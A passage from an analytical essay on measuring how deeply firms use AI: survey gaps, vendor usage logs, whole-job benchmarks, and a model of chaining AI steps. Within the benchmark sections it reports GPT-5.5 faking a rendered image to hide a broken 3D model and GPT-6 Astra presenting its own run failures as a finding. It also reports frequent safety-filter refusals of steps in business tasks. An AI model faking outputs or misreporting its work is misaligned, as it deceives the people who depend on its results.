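The result for worker tasks also doesn't show that individual use is harmless to jobs. Suppose employees start using a chatbot on their own, management notices, and a year later the firm builds AI into the whole department and cuts three posts. Holding the department's AI use fixed would exclude this effect of individual use on jobs. Following the same firms over time would help to distinguish these explanations. BTOS could do some of this, because the Bureau contacts each business every 12 weeks for a year, but it collected the AI supplement for only a few months.

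### "Scaling" AI and redesigning workflows

McKinsey asks respondents what stage their organisation has reached in using AI. Of respondents whose organisations use AI, 44% now say they are scaling it across the enterprise, up from 38% in 2025. The rest are still experimenting or running pilots.

A firm that says it is scaling AI does not necessarily use it deeply, since buying every employee a licence could count as scaling. Much of the scaling may be of chatbots, which 47% of respondents said their organisations were scaling. About two in ten were scaling AI agents across the organisation.

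The question on agents within functions comes closer. McKinsey defined agents for respondents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". At organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% of respondents were scaling such agents in one or more functions, up from 27%. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. These percentages are shares of the full sample, while the 44% is a share of AI users only, but the difference matters little here because nearly nine in ten use AI.

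Scaling agents in one function shows only limited adoption at a company with a dozen functions. An agent can also plan and carry out six steps and then wait for a person to approve the result. The organisations that report the most benefit from AI are more likely than others to have defined when its output needs human validation.

Tinkoff and colleagues call these organisations "high performers". To qualify, a respondent had to attribute at least 5% of EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes) to AI and describe its value as significant. About 6% qualified, the same share as in 2025. About 37% reported any contribution to EBIT, also unchanged, even though more organisations were scaling AI.

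Nearly three-quarters of the high performers had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. McKinsey concludes that redesign distinguishes the two groups.

The numbers of respondents make that lesson less comfortable. There were 92 high performers and 1,429 others, so roughly 70 high performers and 360 others had redesigned workflows. About 16% of the redesigners were high performers, compared with about 2% of those who had not redesigned anything. That is a big difference, but five out of six redesigners still had not reached McKinsey's bar. (The calculation applies McKinsey's weighted percentages to unweighted counts, so it is approximate.)

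The survey can't show that redesign caused the profits. The same person reports both, and a manager who has spent a year rebuilding workflows has reason to believe it paid off. Profitable companies can also absorb the disruption more easily. Respondents decide for themselves what "fundamentally" means, so one redesigned workflow among hundreds may be enough for a yes.

McKinsey's sample also differs greatly from the Census Bureau's. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries online in May and June 2026, and 36% of them worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. It weights responses by each country's share of world GDP, but this does not make the sample representative of firms within each country. The results are best read as describing large companies whose managers are interested in AI.

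McKinsey also sells help with AI, and two of the survey's three lead authors head QuantumBlack, its AI business. It advises firms to redesign whole workflows, a service it sells, though the advice may still be right. Publishing disappointing profit figures is unlikely to hurt a consultancy's business, since a gap between spending and results gives firms a reason to hire one.

### Genpact and Gartner

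Genpact, which runs business operations for other companies, has even more to gain from a wide gap. It calls itself "the Agentic Operations company" in the press release for its own survey, Genpact's *79% of Enterprises Report AI Agents in Production* (2026). Genpact surveyed 2,005 senior decision-makers at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026). All the answers are self-reported.

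The headline 79% combines three levels of use. *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* (Mills, 2026) reports that 27% of respondents had agents in isolated uses, 32% had them in some functions, and only 20% used them broadly and consistently. The study's lead author also told Mills that respondents might have counted chatbots and copilots as agents, so some of the 79% may just be people using ordinary chatbots.

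Only 9% of Genpact's respondents said they had completed a significant transformation of their operating model, meaning how the company organises its work and who is responsible for it. This is a much stricter test than McKinsey's. A company that had rebuilt its claims process last year and was now starting on sales could meet McKinsey's test but not Genpact's. The difference between 9% and McKinsey's figure of a little over a quarter therefore doesn't show that the two surveys' results conflict.

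Genpact also supported the private survey that comes closest to covering human intervention. For HFS Research, Daher, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 545 senior executives at very large companies in *Autonomy requires trust in AI*. They asked for the highest level of autonomy at which each company was "comfortable operating". Autonomy within a particular domain or more broadly was chosen by 22%, while the other 78% chose supervised work, assisted work or no autonomy.

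The report repeatedly restates this as a claim that nearly 80% of companies run their agents under supervision. But being comfortable with a way of using agents is different from using them that way. An executive may be comfortable with agents the company has never built, and a busy employee may already be approving an agent's work without reading it.

Respondents to that survey also named the most advanced kind of agent their company has "deployed or is developing". About a third chose one of the three most autonomous kinds, which include agents that complete multi-step processes with minimal human involvement. Because these answers include projects still in development, the share of companies that run a process this way must be lower.

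Just 3% of organisations say they have hit their productivity and savings goals from AI, according to Moore (2026), in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*. Gartner sells research and advice to companies buying technology. Its figure measures results against each organisation's own goals, not how deeply the organisation uses AI. A company that hoped to save 30% and saved 20% has missed its goal, even though it saved a larger share than a company that met a goal of 2%.

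Gartner's 3% can also be consistent with Genpact's finding that 49% of funded AI initiatives delivered their expected value, because a success rate can fall sharply when it is measured by organisation instead of by project. If every company had five AI projects, each with an independent 49% chance of delivering, all five would deliver in just under 3% of companies (0.49⁵). This example is simplified. Real projects in the same company are more likely to succeed or fail together, and Gartner's respondents may not have judged their goals by whether every project delivered.

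### Two ways to measure the gap

Changing the denominator can be just as misleading. The share of all firms that use AI deeply equals the adoption rate multiplied by the share of adopters that use it deeply. Reports often quote one of these two deep-use shares as if it were the other, though they can move in opposite directions.

Take 1,000 firms. At first, 20% of them use AI and 10% of the users have automated a process end to end. A few years later, 60% use AI and 8% of the users have done so:

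| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 200 | 600 |
| Share of users that are deep | 10% | 8% |
| Deep firms | 20 | 48 |
| Share of all firms that are deep | 2% | 4.8% |
| Adoption rate minus share of all firms that are deep | 18 points | 55.2 points |

In the same group of firms, the share using AI deeply has more than doubled, the share of adopters using it deeply has fallen, and the gap between the adoption and deep-use rates has tripled.

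The share of adopters that use AI deeply could have fallen from 10% to 8% without any firm using it less deeply. For example, 30 of the original 200 users might now be deep users, up from 20, along with 18 of the 400 newcomers. The deep share would then have risen from 10% to 15% among the early users, but the newcomers' 4.5% would lower the average. When adoption spreads quickly, many users are beginners, so the deep share can fall even while experienced firms are making progress.

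The next table shows the survey results on both bases. Where a survey gives only one, the other is calculated from its figures. In the Genpact survey, "adopters" are companies with agents in production.

| Measure of depth | Share of adopters | Share of all firms surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| AI in four or more functions (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) | 43% | 8% |
| AI took over more than a small number of tasks (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) | at most 10% | under 2% |
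| AI scaling across the enterprise (Tinkoff and colleagues) | 44% | 39% |
| Workflows fundamentally redesigned (Tinkoff and colleagues) | about 28% | about 25% |
| Agents used broadly and consistently (Mills) | 25% | 20% |
| Operating-model transformation completed (Mills) | at most 11% | 9% |

Calculating the share from all firms or only from adopters hardly matters for McKinsey, because almost everyone in its sample uses AI, but it changes the Census Bureau's result fivefold. The share of all firms, ideally weighted by employment, suits national totals, such as how much of the economy AI might be changing. The share of adopters is better for studying what usually happens after a firm starts using AI, but only if new and experienced users are separated. McKinsey could do this for some of its sample, since 552 people answered in both 2025 and 2026.

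### A question about human intervention

None of the measures in the table records whether a process runs without people. The Census Bureau's form has a question on whether AI performs tasks that employees used to do, but none on whether anyone reviews the output before it is used.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, runs an annual survey of technology use in enterprises that has a category for AI that automates workflows or assists in decision-making. Because the category combines the two, it can't show how many firms have automated a process end to end. Software that pays insurance claims by itself fits the category, and so does software that shows an adjuster a suggested amount. A firm also needs only one such system to answer yes, whether that system handles ten cases a year or all of them.

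An earlier US survey measured how much firms used AI. *A.I. Adoption in America* (2024) reports that just under 6% of firms used AI in production in 2017. Firms that were only testing it made up 1.1% of all firms, while 2.2% used it in more than a quarter of their production. By that standard, over a third of adopters were already fairly intensive users, though this does not mean they left production to AI.

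Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that the firm is the wrong unit to ask about. A company may have a chatbot it bought, a forecasting model it built and a dozen other systems, and any single answer averages over them. He proposes recording each application separately, by how novel it is, whether the firm built or bought it, what type of AI it uses and what it is for. The application is a sensible unit for studying depth, but his four characteristics don't include human intervention. Two insurers that bought the same claims software for the same purpose could look identical even if only one had an adjuster approve every payment.

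A question that told them apart would have to name a process, fix where it starts and ends, and ask for a count of cases. Paying suppliers is a good first choice because nearly every business does it:

> Think about how this business pays its suppliers' invoices, from the arrival of an invoice to the payment. Of the last 100 invoices it paid, about how many went through without any employee entering, checking or approving anything?
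>
> None · 1 to 24 · 25 to 49 · 50 to 89 · 90 or more · Do not know
>
> For the invoices that went through without an employee, did AI do any of the steps? Yes, most of them · Yes, some of them · No · Do not know
>
> When employees check paid invoices afterwards, about how many in 100 turn out to be wrong? ____ · We do not check · Do not know

The main question leaves out the word "automated" because suppliers and managers use it for systems that a person still supervises. It also leaves out AI because older software can pay invoices too. The follow-up question distinguishes AI from older software. The error question helps identify firms that score 100 by paying all the invoices they receive, whether or not they are correct.

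Asking only about invoices would miss most of what many firms do, so the survey should repeat the questions for the process that takes up the most employee hours and ask respondents to write down where that process starts and ends. Choosing by hours stops firms from picking the process they most want to show off, and the written start and end points let researchers see where two firms have defined the same process differently.

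Adding these questions to an existing survey would be fairly cheap. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, argues that the statistical infrastructure for better measurement of AI is already in place. The Census Bureau put its AI supplement through two rounds of cognitive testing, in which interviewers find out how respondents understand a question, and the new questions would need the same testing. The phrase "checking or approving" is the most likely to cause problems, because an honest firm would answer "none" even if its employees approved every invoice without reading it.

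Many firms may not know the answer either. Some can evidently count the cases that finish without a person. Genpact told Mills that about 40% of journal entries in one of its legal entities go through without manual intervention. But only 10% of the companies that Daher and colleagues surveyed use measures designed for agents, such as how often a workflow finishes without a person. Most of the rest may be right to answer "do not know", even where their own software records every case.

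## Observing what is delegated: usage records and tests of whole jobs

Companies that sell AI models keep logs of how customers use them, and some publish analyses of those logs. Unlike surveys, these records don't depend on what a manager remembers or thinks worth reporting. They show how much text the models produce, what sort of work it is for and how much of a task the user hands over. They don't show what happens to the output, so they aren't enough to establish that a process runs without people.

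### Seven times as many tokens

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot that OpenAI sells to organisations. All five authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors. They followed organisations that signed up between January 2024 and March 2026, and examined who used the product and for what six months after sign-up. The breakdown by job covers 1,764 organisations and 17.4 million messages, and the breakdown by task covers 973 organisations and 8.7 million. Software classified the messages.

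They measure volume mainly in output tokens. Language models read and write text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one, so a one-page letter takes several hundred. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the number of tokens ChatGPT Enterprise produced rose about sevenfold. For organisations that had adopted it by June 2025, the number rose nearly fourfold. If the June total is 1, the March total is about 7, and the older customers account for nearly 4 of that, so about half of the growth came from firms that every survey would already have counted as adopters.

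Token counts capture growth that an adoption rate can't show, but that growth doesn't require a firm to change its processes. A firm's token count can quadruple because more employees have started using the chatbot, because each of them asks more often, or because the answers have become longer. The timing also suggests that learning inside firms was not the main cause. Use accelerated in early 2026 among all groups of customers at once, regardless of how long they had had the product. If firms were deepening their use mainly through experience, the longest-standing customers should have sped up first. Chatterji and colleagues infer that something affected customers generally, and better models are an obvious candidate.

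Token counts also depend on the model. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens in coding tests as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored slightly higher. A firm that switched from Sol to Astra and did the same work would seem to have cut its AI use by two-thirds.

Deep automation may need very few output tokens. If an insurer's adjusters request 2,000 draft letters a month at 600 tokens each, and correct every one, the insurer uses 1.2 million output tokens a month. If a competitor's software reads 10,000 claims in the same month and writes only "pay" or "refer" for each, at perhaps five tokens a claim, it uses 50,000. The first insurer uses 24 times as many tokens, but the second has automated far more of its work.

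The records are better evidence of how widely use spreads within a firm. At the average organisation, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of weekly users, executives about 9%, and finance and marketing staff about 5% each. More than half of users did some documentation or technical writing in a given week. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm. Many job titles were missing, and the researchers didn't know how many people each firm employed in each job, so these figures can't show whether, for example, accountants are more likely than engineers to use AI. Still, the spread over many jobs and tasks resembles the "widespread but shallow" pattern that Bick and colleagues found among workers.

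Larger US public companies were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise but used it less per employee. An employment-weighted adoption rate counts every employee of a large adopter, so it probably overstates AI use at large firms even more than at small ones.

Chatterji and colleagues state that their task results "do not measure downstream work products, productivity effects, or changes in organizational routines". They also left out OpenAI's API, which lets a customer's software send requests directly to a model. An insurer that settles claims without an adjuster would very likely use an API, because no employee is there to type into a chat window. Even if its whole claims department ran on OpenAI's models, that usage could be missing from the sevenfold rise.

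### What Anthropic counts as automation

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes figures on API use, and its Economic Index sorts requests into automation and augmentation. For the January index, Anthropic had Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts (Anthropic, 2026). A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task and takes the result, or only passes back things like error messages until the result works. It counts as augmentation if the user refines the work with Claude over several turns, asks for an explanation, or has Claude check something the user wrote.

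In its September 2025 index, Anthropic put the automated share at 77% for business use of the API and about 50% for Claude.ai, its chat product. Coding was still moving from chat to more automated API use in February 2026, according to a later Anthropic report.

The 77% figure is compatible with the Census Bureau's survey, in which fewer than 2% of firms had used AI to replace more than a small number of tasks. The Census figure counts firms, including all those that don't use AI, while Anthropic's counts requests from firms that have already connected their software to Claude. A company that sends a million requests a day therefore affects the 77% far more than one that sends ten.

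A delegated request also covers much less work than an automated process. When the insurer's claims software sends photographs to a model for a damage estimate, nobody exchanges messages with the model, so the request looks like automation. If an adjuster then checks the estimate, the step is only augmented, but the transcript doesn't show this because it ends before she sees the estimate.

The classification can also miss automation. A programmer might spend a week discussing the design of a new claims system with Claude, which would count as augmentation. If the finished system pays simple claims by fixed rules and never calls Claude, the index will not record the automation that those conversations produced.

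Even so, the distinction between automation and augmentation seems meaningful. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) found that employment trends in an occupation were correlated with automation-type use of AI but not with augmentation-type use. This correlation across occupations doesn't show that delegation caused the changes in employment.

### Longer delegated work

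By mid-2026 Anthropic had concluded that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people used Claude, because more of the work consisted of long tasks that an agent carries out alone. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) therefore rates how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. It compares Claude Code, a programming agent that people also use for other work, with ordinary chat and Cowork, an agent for office tasks.

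Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more of the same kind of task, and the rest from a different mix of tasks. The greater delegation is clearest for blog posts. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took a single prompt. That single prompt is good evidence of delegation, though an editor may still have rewritten the post before publication.

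The same report shows why token counts are an unreliable guide to delegation. Types of output that used more tokens tended to leave more decisions to Claude. But work conversations on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third, mostly because people stayed more involved. People took 1.53 times as many turns, while Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn.

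OpenAI's records show a similar move towards agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston and colleagues, 2026) uses data from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Weekly use of Codex rose sharply in the first half of 2026, although it had far fewer users than ChatGPT. The shift was smallest among individual customers, larger among organisations, and largest among OpenAI's own staff.

Johnston and colleagues point out that a single use of an agent can correspond to a whole delegated workflow, so these records reveal more about depth than a count of chat messages does. But they don't show whether anyone reviews the result, so a bug fix that an engineer reads line by line looks the same as one nobody checks.

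### Whole jobs, judged by people

Usage records show what people hand over to AI, while tests can show how much they could hand over. The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, gives AI agents complete freelance projects. One project is to make a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another is to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

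Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 projects, chosen from 550 that the organisers collected from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The index excludes work that needs physical labour, contact with the client or a long wait to judge the results. Human evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of AI results that pass.

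The best score so far is 15.8%, or about 38 of 240 projects, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The Center for AI Safety published these results in July 2026 in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. When the index launched less than a year earlier, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects.

Better models probably explain much of that rise, but not all of it. Each agent's spending limit per project also rose from $30 in the launch round to $50 by July ($150 for Fable 5), and by then a second AI agent criticised each draft and sent it back for improvement. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so 15.8% probably understates what the newest models can do.

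Longer projects were no harder for the agents than shorter ones. The agents finished some work in minutes that takes a person hours, such as coding, and failed at some that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music. A manager therefore can't assume that the shortest jobs are the easiest to automate.

AI was also poor at recognising its own failures, which is a more serious problem for unsupervised work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.25%. Even if the judge had passed every project that people passed, people would still have rejected about 65% of the projects it passed. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a picture of a redesigned bathroom from a 3D model. Its 3D model was malformed, so it used an image generator to fake an attractive picture. A judge would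 have to open the 3D file to notice. A firm that used AI both to do such work and to check it would send a lot of bad work to its customers.

The automation rate, however, is all-or-nothing. If an agent completes nine-tenths of an advertisement and a designer fixes the rest in an hour, the project counts as a failure, even though the designer may have saved two days. The index also contains a lot of design, video and 3D work, but little that resembles paying invoices or checking insurance documents. Although it is a fair test of whether AI can replace a freelancer on a whole commission, it is therefore a poor guide to how many routine office processes AI could run.

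### A research group tests its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, ran a comparable test on office work. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders judged the models' work by the same standards as a human employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

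Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it, so the 65% figure doesn't mean AI could take over 65% of the work. The requirements that the models missed were often the important ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An employee who accepted the report because most of it looked right would have published a false result.

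*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a later round that included those two newer models, and again no model met the employee standard. This result is partly due to how Epoch chooses the tasks. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. If Epoch removes each task that AI learns to do, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI can't do, even as Epoch's staff do less and less of the work.

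Scores are higher on some other professional tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% on APEX-Agents, a set of multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* notes that about 90% of those tasks end in a written answer, which graders mark against a list of requirements. Remote Labor Index projects require finished files such as videos and 3D models. This difference in output could explain much of the gap between 75.5% and the 15.8% scored on the Remote Labor Index, so neither score represents professional work in general.

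Software that connects business applications comes closer to the processes that firms might automate. Zapier, which sells such software, tests whether agents leave simulated business systems in the correct final state. On its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 31.4% of 657 tasks with help from another model. Claude's safety filter refused a step in about 40% of the tasks, and the other model had to do that step. Such a refusal would stop an unattended process, as a mistake would.

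### Technical limits or organisational ones

These results support the technical explanation of the gap between adoption and end-to-end automation, which is that firms keep people in the process because AI can't yet be trusted to do all of it. The organisational explanation is that AI could already do much more than firms ask of it, but firms haven't worked out how to reorganise around it.

Executives tend to give the organisational explanation. *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (Peck, 2026), published by Axios, describes a private dinner for human-resources executives. One had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear record of the value it had created. Others thought companies might have to redesign entire workflows to get the benefits. Brian Elliott of Charter, the workplace consultancy that hosted the dinner, said that individuals report gains but their companies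 see hardly any results. He also said that AI has made writing code faster but has not sped up decisions about what to do with the code.

These accounts are plausible, but they are anecdotes, and several of the people telling them benefit from the problem. Elliott's firm advises companies on work. Rob Hornby, co-chief executive of the consultancy AlixPartners, told Axios that his firm was getting an influx of business from companies trying to work out what to do with AI. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic names "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth. That is more comfortable for a seller of AI to report than that its models are not capable enough.

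Limits in what the models could do, rather than organisation alone, seem to have held back automation at Epoch. Its staff study AI for a living, wanted to see how much of their work they could automate, and wrote the tests themselves, but they still couldn't hand over the tasks that remained in the test. When a model became good enough at basic charts, they soon automated part of that step. But a small research group has few of the departments, old computer systems and approval rules that slow down a bank, so Epoch's experience is weak evidence of what would happen at a bank if the models were good enough.

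In the Codex records, by contrast, OpenAI's staff moved to agents faster than its customers did, even though many of those customers could use the same product. Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI sets no limits on how much its employees use AI, and that they share a lot of knowledge about what works. Other firms could copy these organisational advantages. Some of the difference must also come from the work itself, since OpenAI employs many programmers and code is easier to check than most other output.

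The answer therefore probably varies by process. The technical explanation is enough for a commission like the tree-care advertisement, because most attempts aren't good enough to sell. It is much weaker for routine processes with clear rules. In the 1980s, Ford had a computer match deliveries to orders and prepare the cheques without AI, so the limits of today's models can hardly explain why a firm still does this by hand.

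Operating costs complicate both explanations. With Fable 5's limit of $150 per attempt, a hundred attempts at Remote Labor Index projects would cost up to $15,000 and produce about 16 acceptable results, or roughly $950 each. Freelancers cost an average of $633 per project. The $950 figure is an upper bound on operating costs because most attempts cost less than the limit, and a sensible firm would send the AI only the kinds of project it does well. But it excludes the wages of whoever has to find the 16 good results among the hundred.

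Such costs may not be an obstacle for long. Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. A firm can still end up paying more if it keeps moving to the newest model or gives agents longer tasks. GPT-6 Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's lower token use cancelled out the higher price in Artificial Analysis' coding tests, but not in the company's broader set of tests.

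Some obstacles are both technical and organisational. Peck reports that some banks are holding back partly because they could be liable if an agent spends a customer's money on an unwanted purchase. These banks are cautious because agents make mistakes, though a consultant may see this as resistance to change. More reliable agents would make them less cautious without any reorganisation. But even a very reliable agent will sometimes buy the wrong thing, and somebody still has to decide whether the bank, the customer or the agent's supplier pays.

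## Why automating part of a process saves less than it seems

Even where AI does a step well and everybody agrees who is liable for mistakes, speeding up that step may save little, because the other steps take as long as before. Suppose the claim for the kitchen floor takes an adjuster 100 minutes of work, including 30 minutes drafting letters and file notes. A tool that cuts drafting time by 80% saves 24 minutes. The claim now takes 76 minutes, so the adjuster can settle about 1.32 times as many claims an hour (100/76).

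The tool's seller can truthfully advertise drafting at five times the speed, but the insurer's productivity gain is 32%. If drafting took no time at all, the claim would still take 70 minutes and the gain would be 43%, which is the most that any drafting software could achieve.

In general, if a step takes a share *s* of the labour and AI cuts its time by a fraction *c*, output per hour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s* × *c*). Halving the time spent on a step that takes 5% of the labour raises output per hour by only 2.6%. Many of the uses that surveys count, such as tidying emails, are probably closer to this case than to the drafting example.

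### Minutes of work and days of waiting

The 100 minutes are labour time, but the homeowner cares more about how long she waits. That might be ten working days, because her claim spends most of the time in queues. Ten eight-hour days are 4,800 minutes, so saving 24 minutes shortens her wait by 0.5 per cent. Mutual Benefit Life's redesign cut turnaround so sharply because it removed this kind of waiting. If the insurer merged two queues and paid her in three days, the claim would still take 100 minutes of labour, so output per hour worked would not change.

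Faster drafting can even make the wait longer. Ten adjusters working 480 minutes a day settle 48 claims without the tool and could settle 63 with it. If every payment needs approval from a supervisor who can handle 50 a day, the insurer pays 50 claims a day instead of 48, a gain of 4%, and the backlog of claims awaiting approval grows by 13 a day.

Each adjuster saves nearly two hours a day if she handles as many claims as before. The number of claims stays about the same when adjusters work faster, so the insurer benefits only if it pays for fewer hours or finds the adjusters other useful work. A department of 50 adjusters could manage with 38, but a department with only one would still need her. If adjusters spend the time on longer breaks, they are better off, but the insurer gets the same output for the same wages.

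Moving workers to the remaining steps is harder when different people do different steps. If clerks did all the drafting, the tool would free up the clerks but not the adjusters, so the insurer could settle more claims only by training clerks to assess them. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation across a whole economy, includes the same problem. In the model, the faster workers move from automated tasks to the remaining ones, the less those remaining tasks hold back total output.

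### One check for several steps

The drafting example treats each step separately. Demirer and colleagues argue that this leaves out much of what AI can save, because the cost of using AI on a step depends on whether a person or AI does the steps next to it. They model production as a fixed sequence of required steps. A person can do each step by hand or with AI help, or AI can do several steps in a row as a chain, with one check at the end.

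If the AI's output fails the check, the worker asks again. Let *t* be the time for one request and check, *q* the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *E* the expected time for one AI step. The worker always spends *t* once, and with probability 1 − *q* she has to start over, so *E* = *t* + (1 − *q*)*E*, which gives *E* = *t*/*q*. A chain works only if every step succeeds, so its expected time is *t* divided by the product of all the success probabilities.

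Three consecutive steps in the claim are reading the builder's quote, comparing the damage with the policy, and estimating the repair cost. In this example, each takes the adjuster 15 minutes by hand, or 45 in total. Asking AI to do the work and checking the result takes 10 minutes, whether the request covers one step or all three, and AI succeeds at each step with probability 0.64.

At 10 minutes per attempt and a 64% success rate, using AI for one step takes an average of 10/0.64, or 15.6 minutes, which is slightly longer than doing it by hand. The same is true of all three steps, so a manager who tested AI on one step at a time would reject it for each. But using AI for all three in a chain takes 10/0.64³, or about 38 minutes, and saves nearly 7. The chain succeeds only 26% of the time, so the adjuster needs almost four attempts on average, but it still saves time because each attempt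 takes only 10 minutes and one success replaces 45 minutes of manual work.

The best arrangement changes as AI becomes more reliable:

| Success rate per step | Minutes for one AI step | Cheapest way to do all three steps | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20.0 | All by hand | 45.0 |
| 0.55 | 18.2 | All by hand | 45.0 |
| 0.60 | 16.7 | Two-step chain, one step by hand | 42.8 |
| 0.64 | 15.6 | Three-step chain | 38.1 |
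| 0.70 | 14.3 | Three-step chain | 29.2 |
| 0.80 | 12.5 | Three-step chain | 19.5 |
| 0.90 | 11.1 | Three-step chain | 13.7 |

Raising reliability from 0.50 to 0.55 saves nothing, because the insurer still has no reason to use AI for these steps. A two-step chain starts to save time at about 0.58, and the full chain saves the most from about 0.63. The total time doesn't drop suddenly at that point, but the saving from another percentage point of reliability rises from 0.8 minutes to 1.9. By 0.90, another point saves about half a minute.

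Demirer and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. Returns to better AI shrink as long as the firm keeps the same arrangement, and usually jump when it switches to a new one. They offer this as one explanation for the productivity J-curve, in which the gains from a new technology arrive late. The insurer's figures could stay unchanged through years of improving models, and this would not show that the models are useless or the managers slow. At a success rate of 0.90, the chain saves 31 of the claim's 100 minutes, slightly more than instant drafting would.

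### Neighbours and the order of work

In the example, all three steps are alike. When steps differ, giving AI a step it does badly can save time. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, a person needs 25, 6 and 8 minutes for three steps. AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, and one check takes 25, 3.5 and 4 minutes. If each step is judged separately, only the last should go to AI, and the process takes 35.4 minutes. A chain of all three takes 15.6 minutes. Although AI usually fails at the middle step, doing that step by hand would break the chain, and somebody would then have to spend 25 minutes doing or checking the first step separately.

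The order of the steps matters for the same reason. Another of their examples has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't. If the two kinds alternate, the plan that takes the least time uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. If the same steps are reordered so that the two suitable ones are next to each other, the same AI can do them as a chain, and the total falls to 24.2 minutes.

Demirer and colleagues take the order of steps as given, but many firms can change theirs. A firm could put the steps AI does well next to each other and get savings from a model it already has. This gives process redesign a precise purpose, which Hammer's slogans lacked. Some orders can't change, since the insurer, for example, has to read the quote before it can decide on an amount.

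### Jobs that stay fixed and jobs that change

So far the adjuster's job has stayed the same, which Demirer and colleagues call the short run. The firm chooses which steps to give to AI, while job boundaries and wages stay fixed. In the long run, it can also redraw the jobs. A job with more kinds of steps needs more skill and therefore a higher wage, which the firm pays even while the worker does something easy. Splitting the job avoids that waste but creates a hand-off, the time one worker spends passing the work to another. For example, a university has a professor wipe the board because finding and briefing a lower-paid worker in the middle of a lecture would cost more.

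An earlier version of the paper gives a numerical example. One step needs 2 units of skill and 4 of time, the next needs 4 of skill and 2 of time, and a hand-off takes 5 units of time. Labour cost is skill multiplied by time. One worker doing both steps costs (2 + 4) × (4 + 2) = 36, while two specialists cost 2 × (4 + 5) + 4 × 2 = 26, so the firm employs two. If AI reduces each step to 2 units of skill and 2 of time, keeping both jobs costs 18 and merging them costs 16. A firm that kept both jobs would therefore save 8 of the possible 10 units. With other numbers, AI can make it cheaper to split jobs, and Demirer and colleagues don't predict whether merging or splitting will be more common.

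In the long run, a firm's costs can also fall while its productivity falls. In another example from the earlier version, a step takes 5 units of time and 5 of skill by hand. AI succeeds at it only one time in eight, so supervising the AI takes 8 units of time but only 1 unit of skill. The firm's cost falls from 25 to 8, but output per hour falls by more than a third, so anybody judging the change by output per hour would think that the AI had failed.

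### How much depends on the check

These savings depend heavily on assuming that checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step. In the claim example, the adjuster spends 10 minutes on the repair estimate whether or not she read the quote herself. If she needed 12 minutes because she had to look back at the quote, the three-step chain would take 45.8 minutes at a success rate of 0.64, longer than manual work. As Demirer and colleagues note, chaining can keep its advantage despite some extra checking time per step, but the worker spends that extra time on every attempt, and here she makes nearly four on average.

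They also assume that each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. If the AI failed because the builder's handwriting is illegible, it will probably fail again. If she gives the AI one attempt and does all three steps herself when it fails, the expected time is 10 + 0.74 × 45, or about 43 minutes, so most of the saving disappears.

The formula also makes chains look worse by treating failures at different steps as independent. AI may succeed at every step of a simple claim and fail at every step of a messy one. In the extreme case where the failures always coincide, the whole chain succeeds 64% of the time and takes 15.6 minutes instead of 38.

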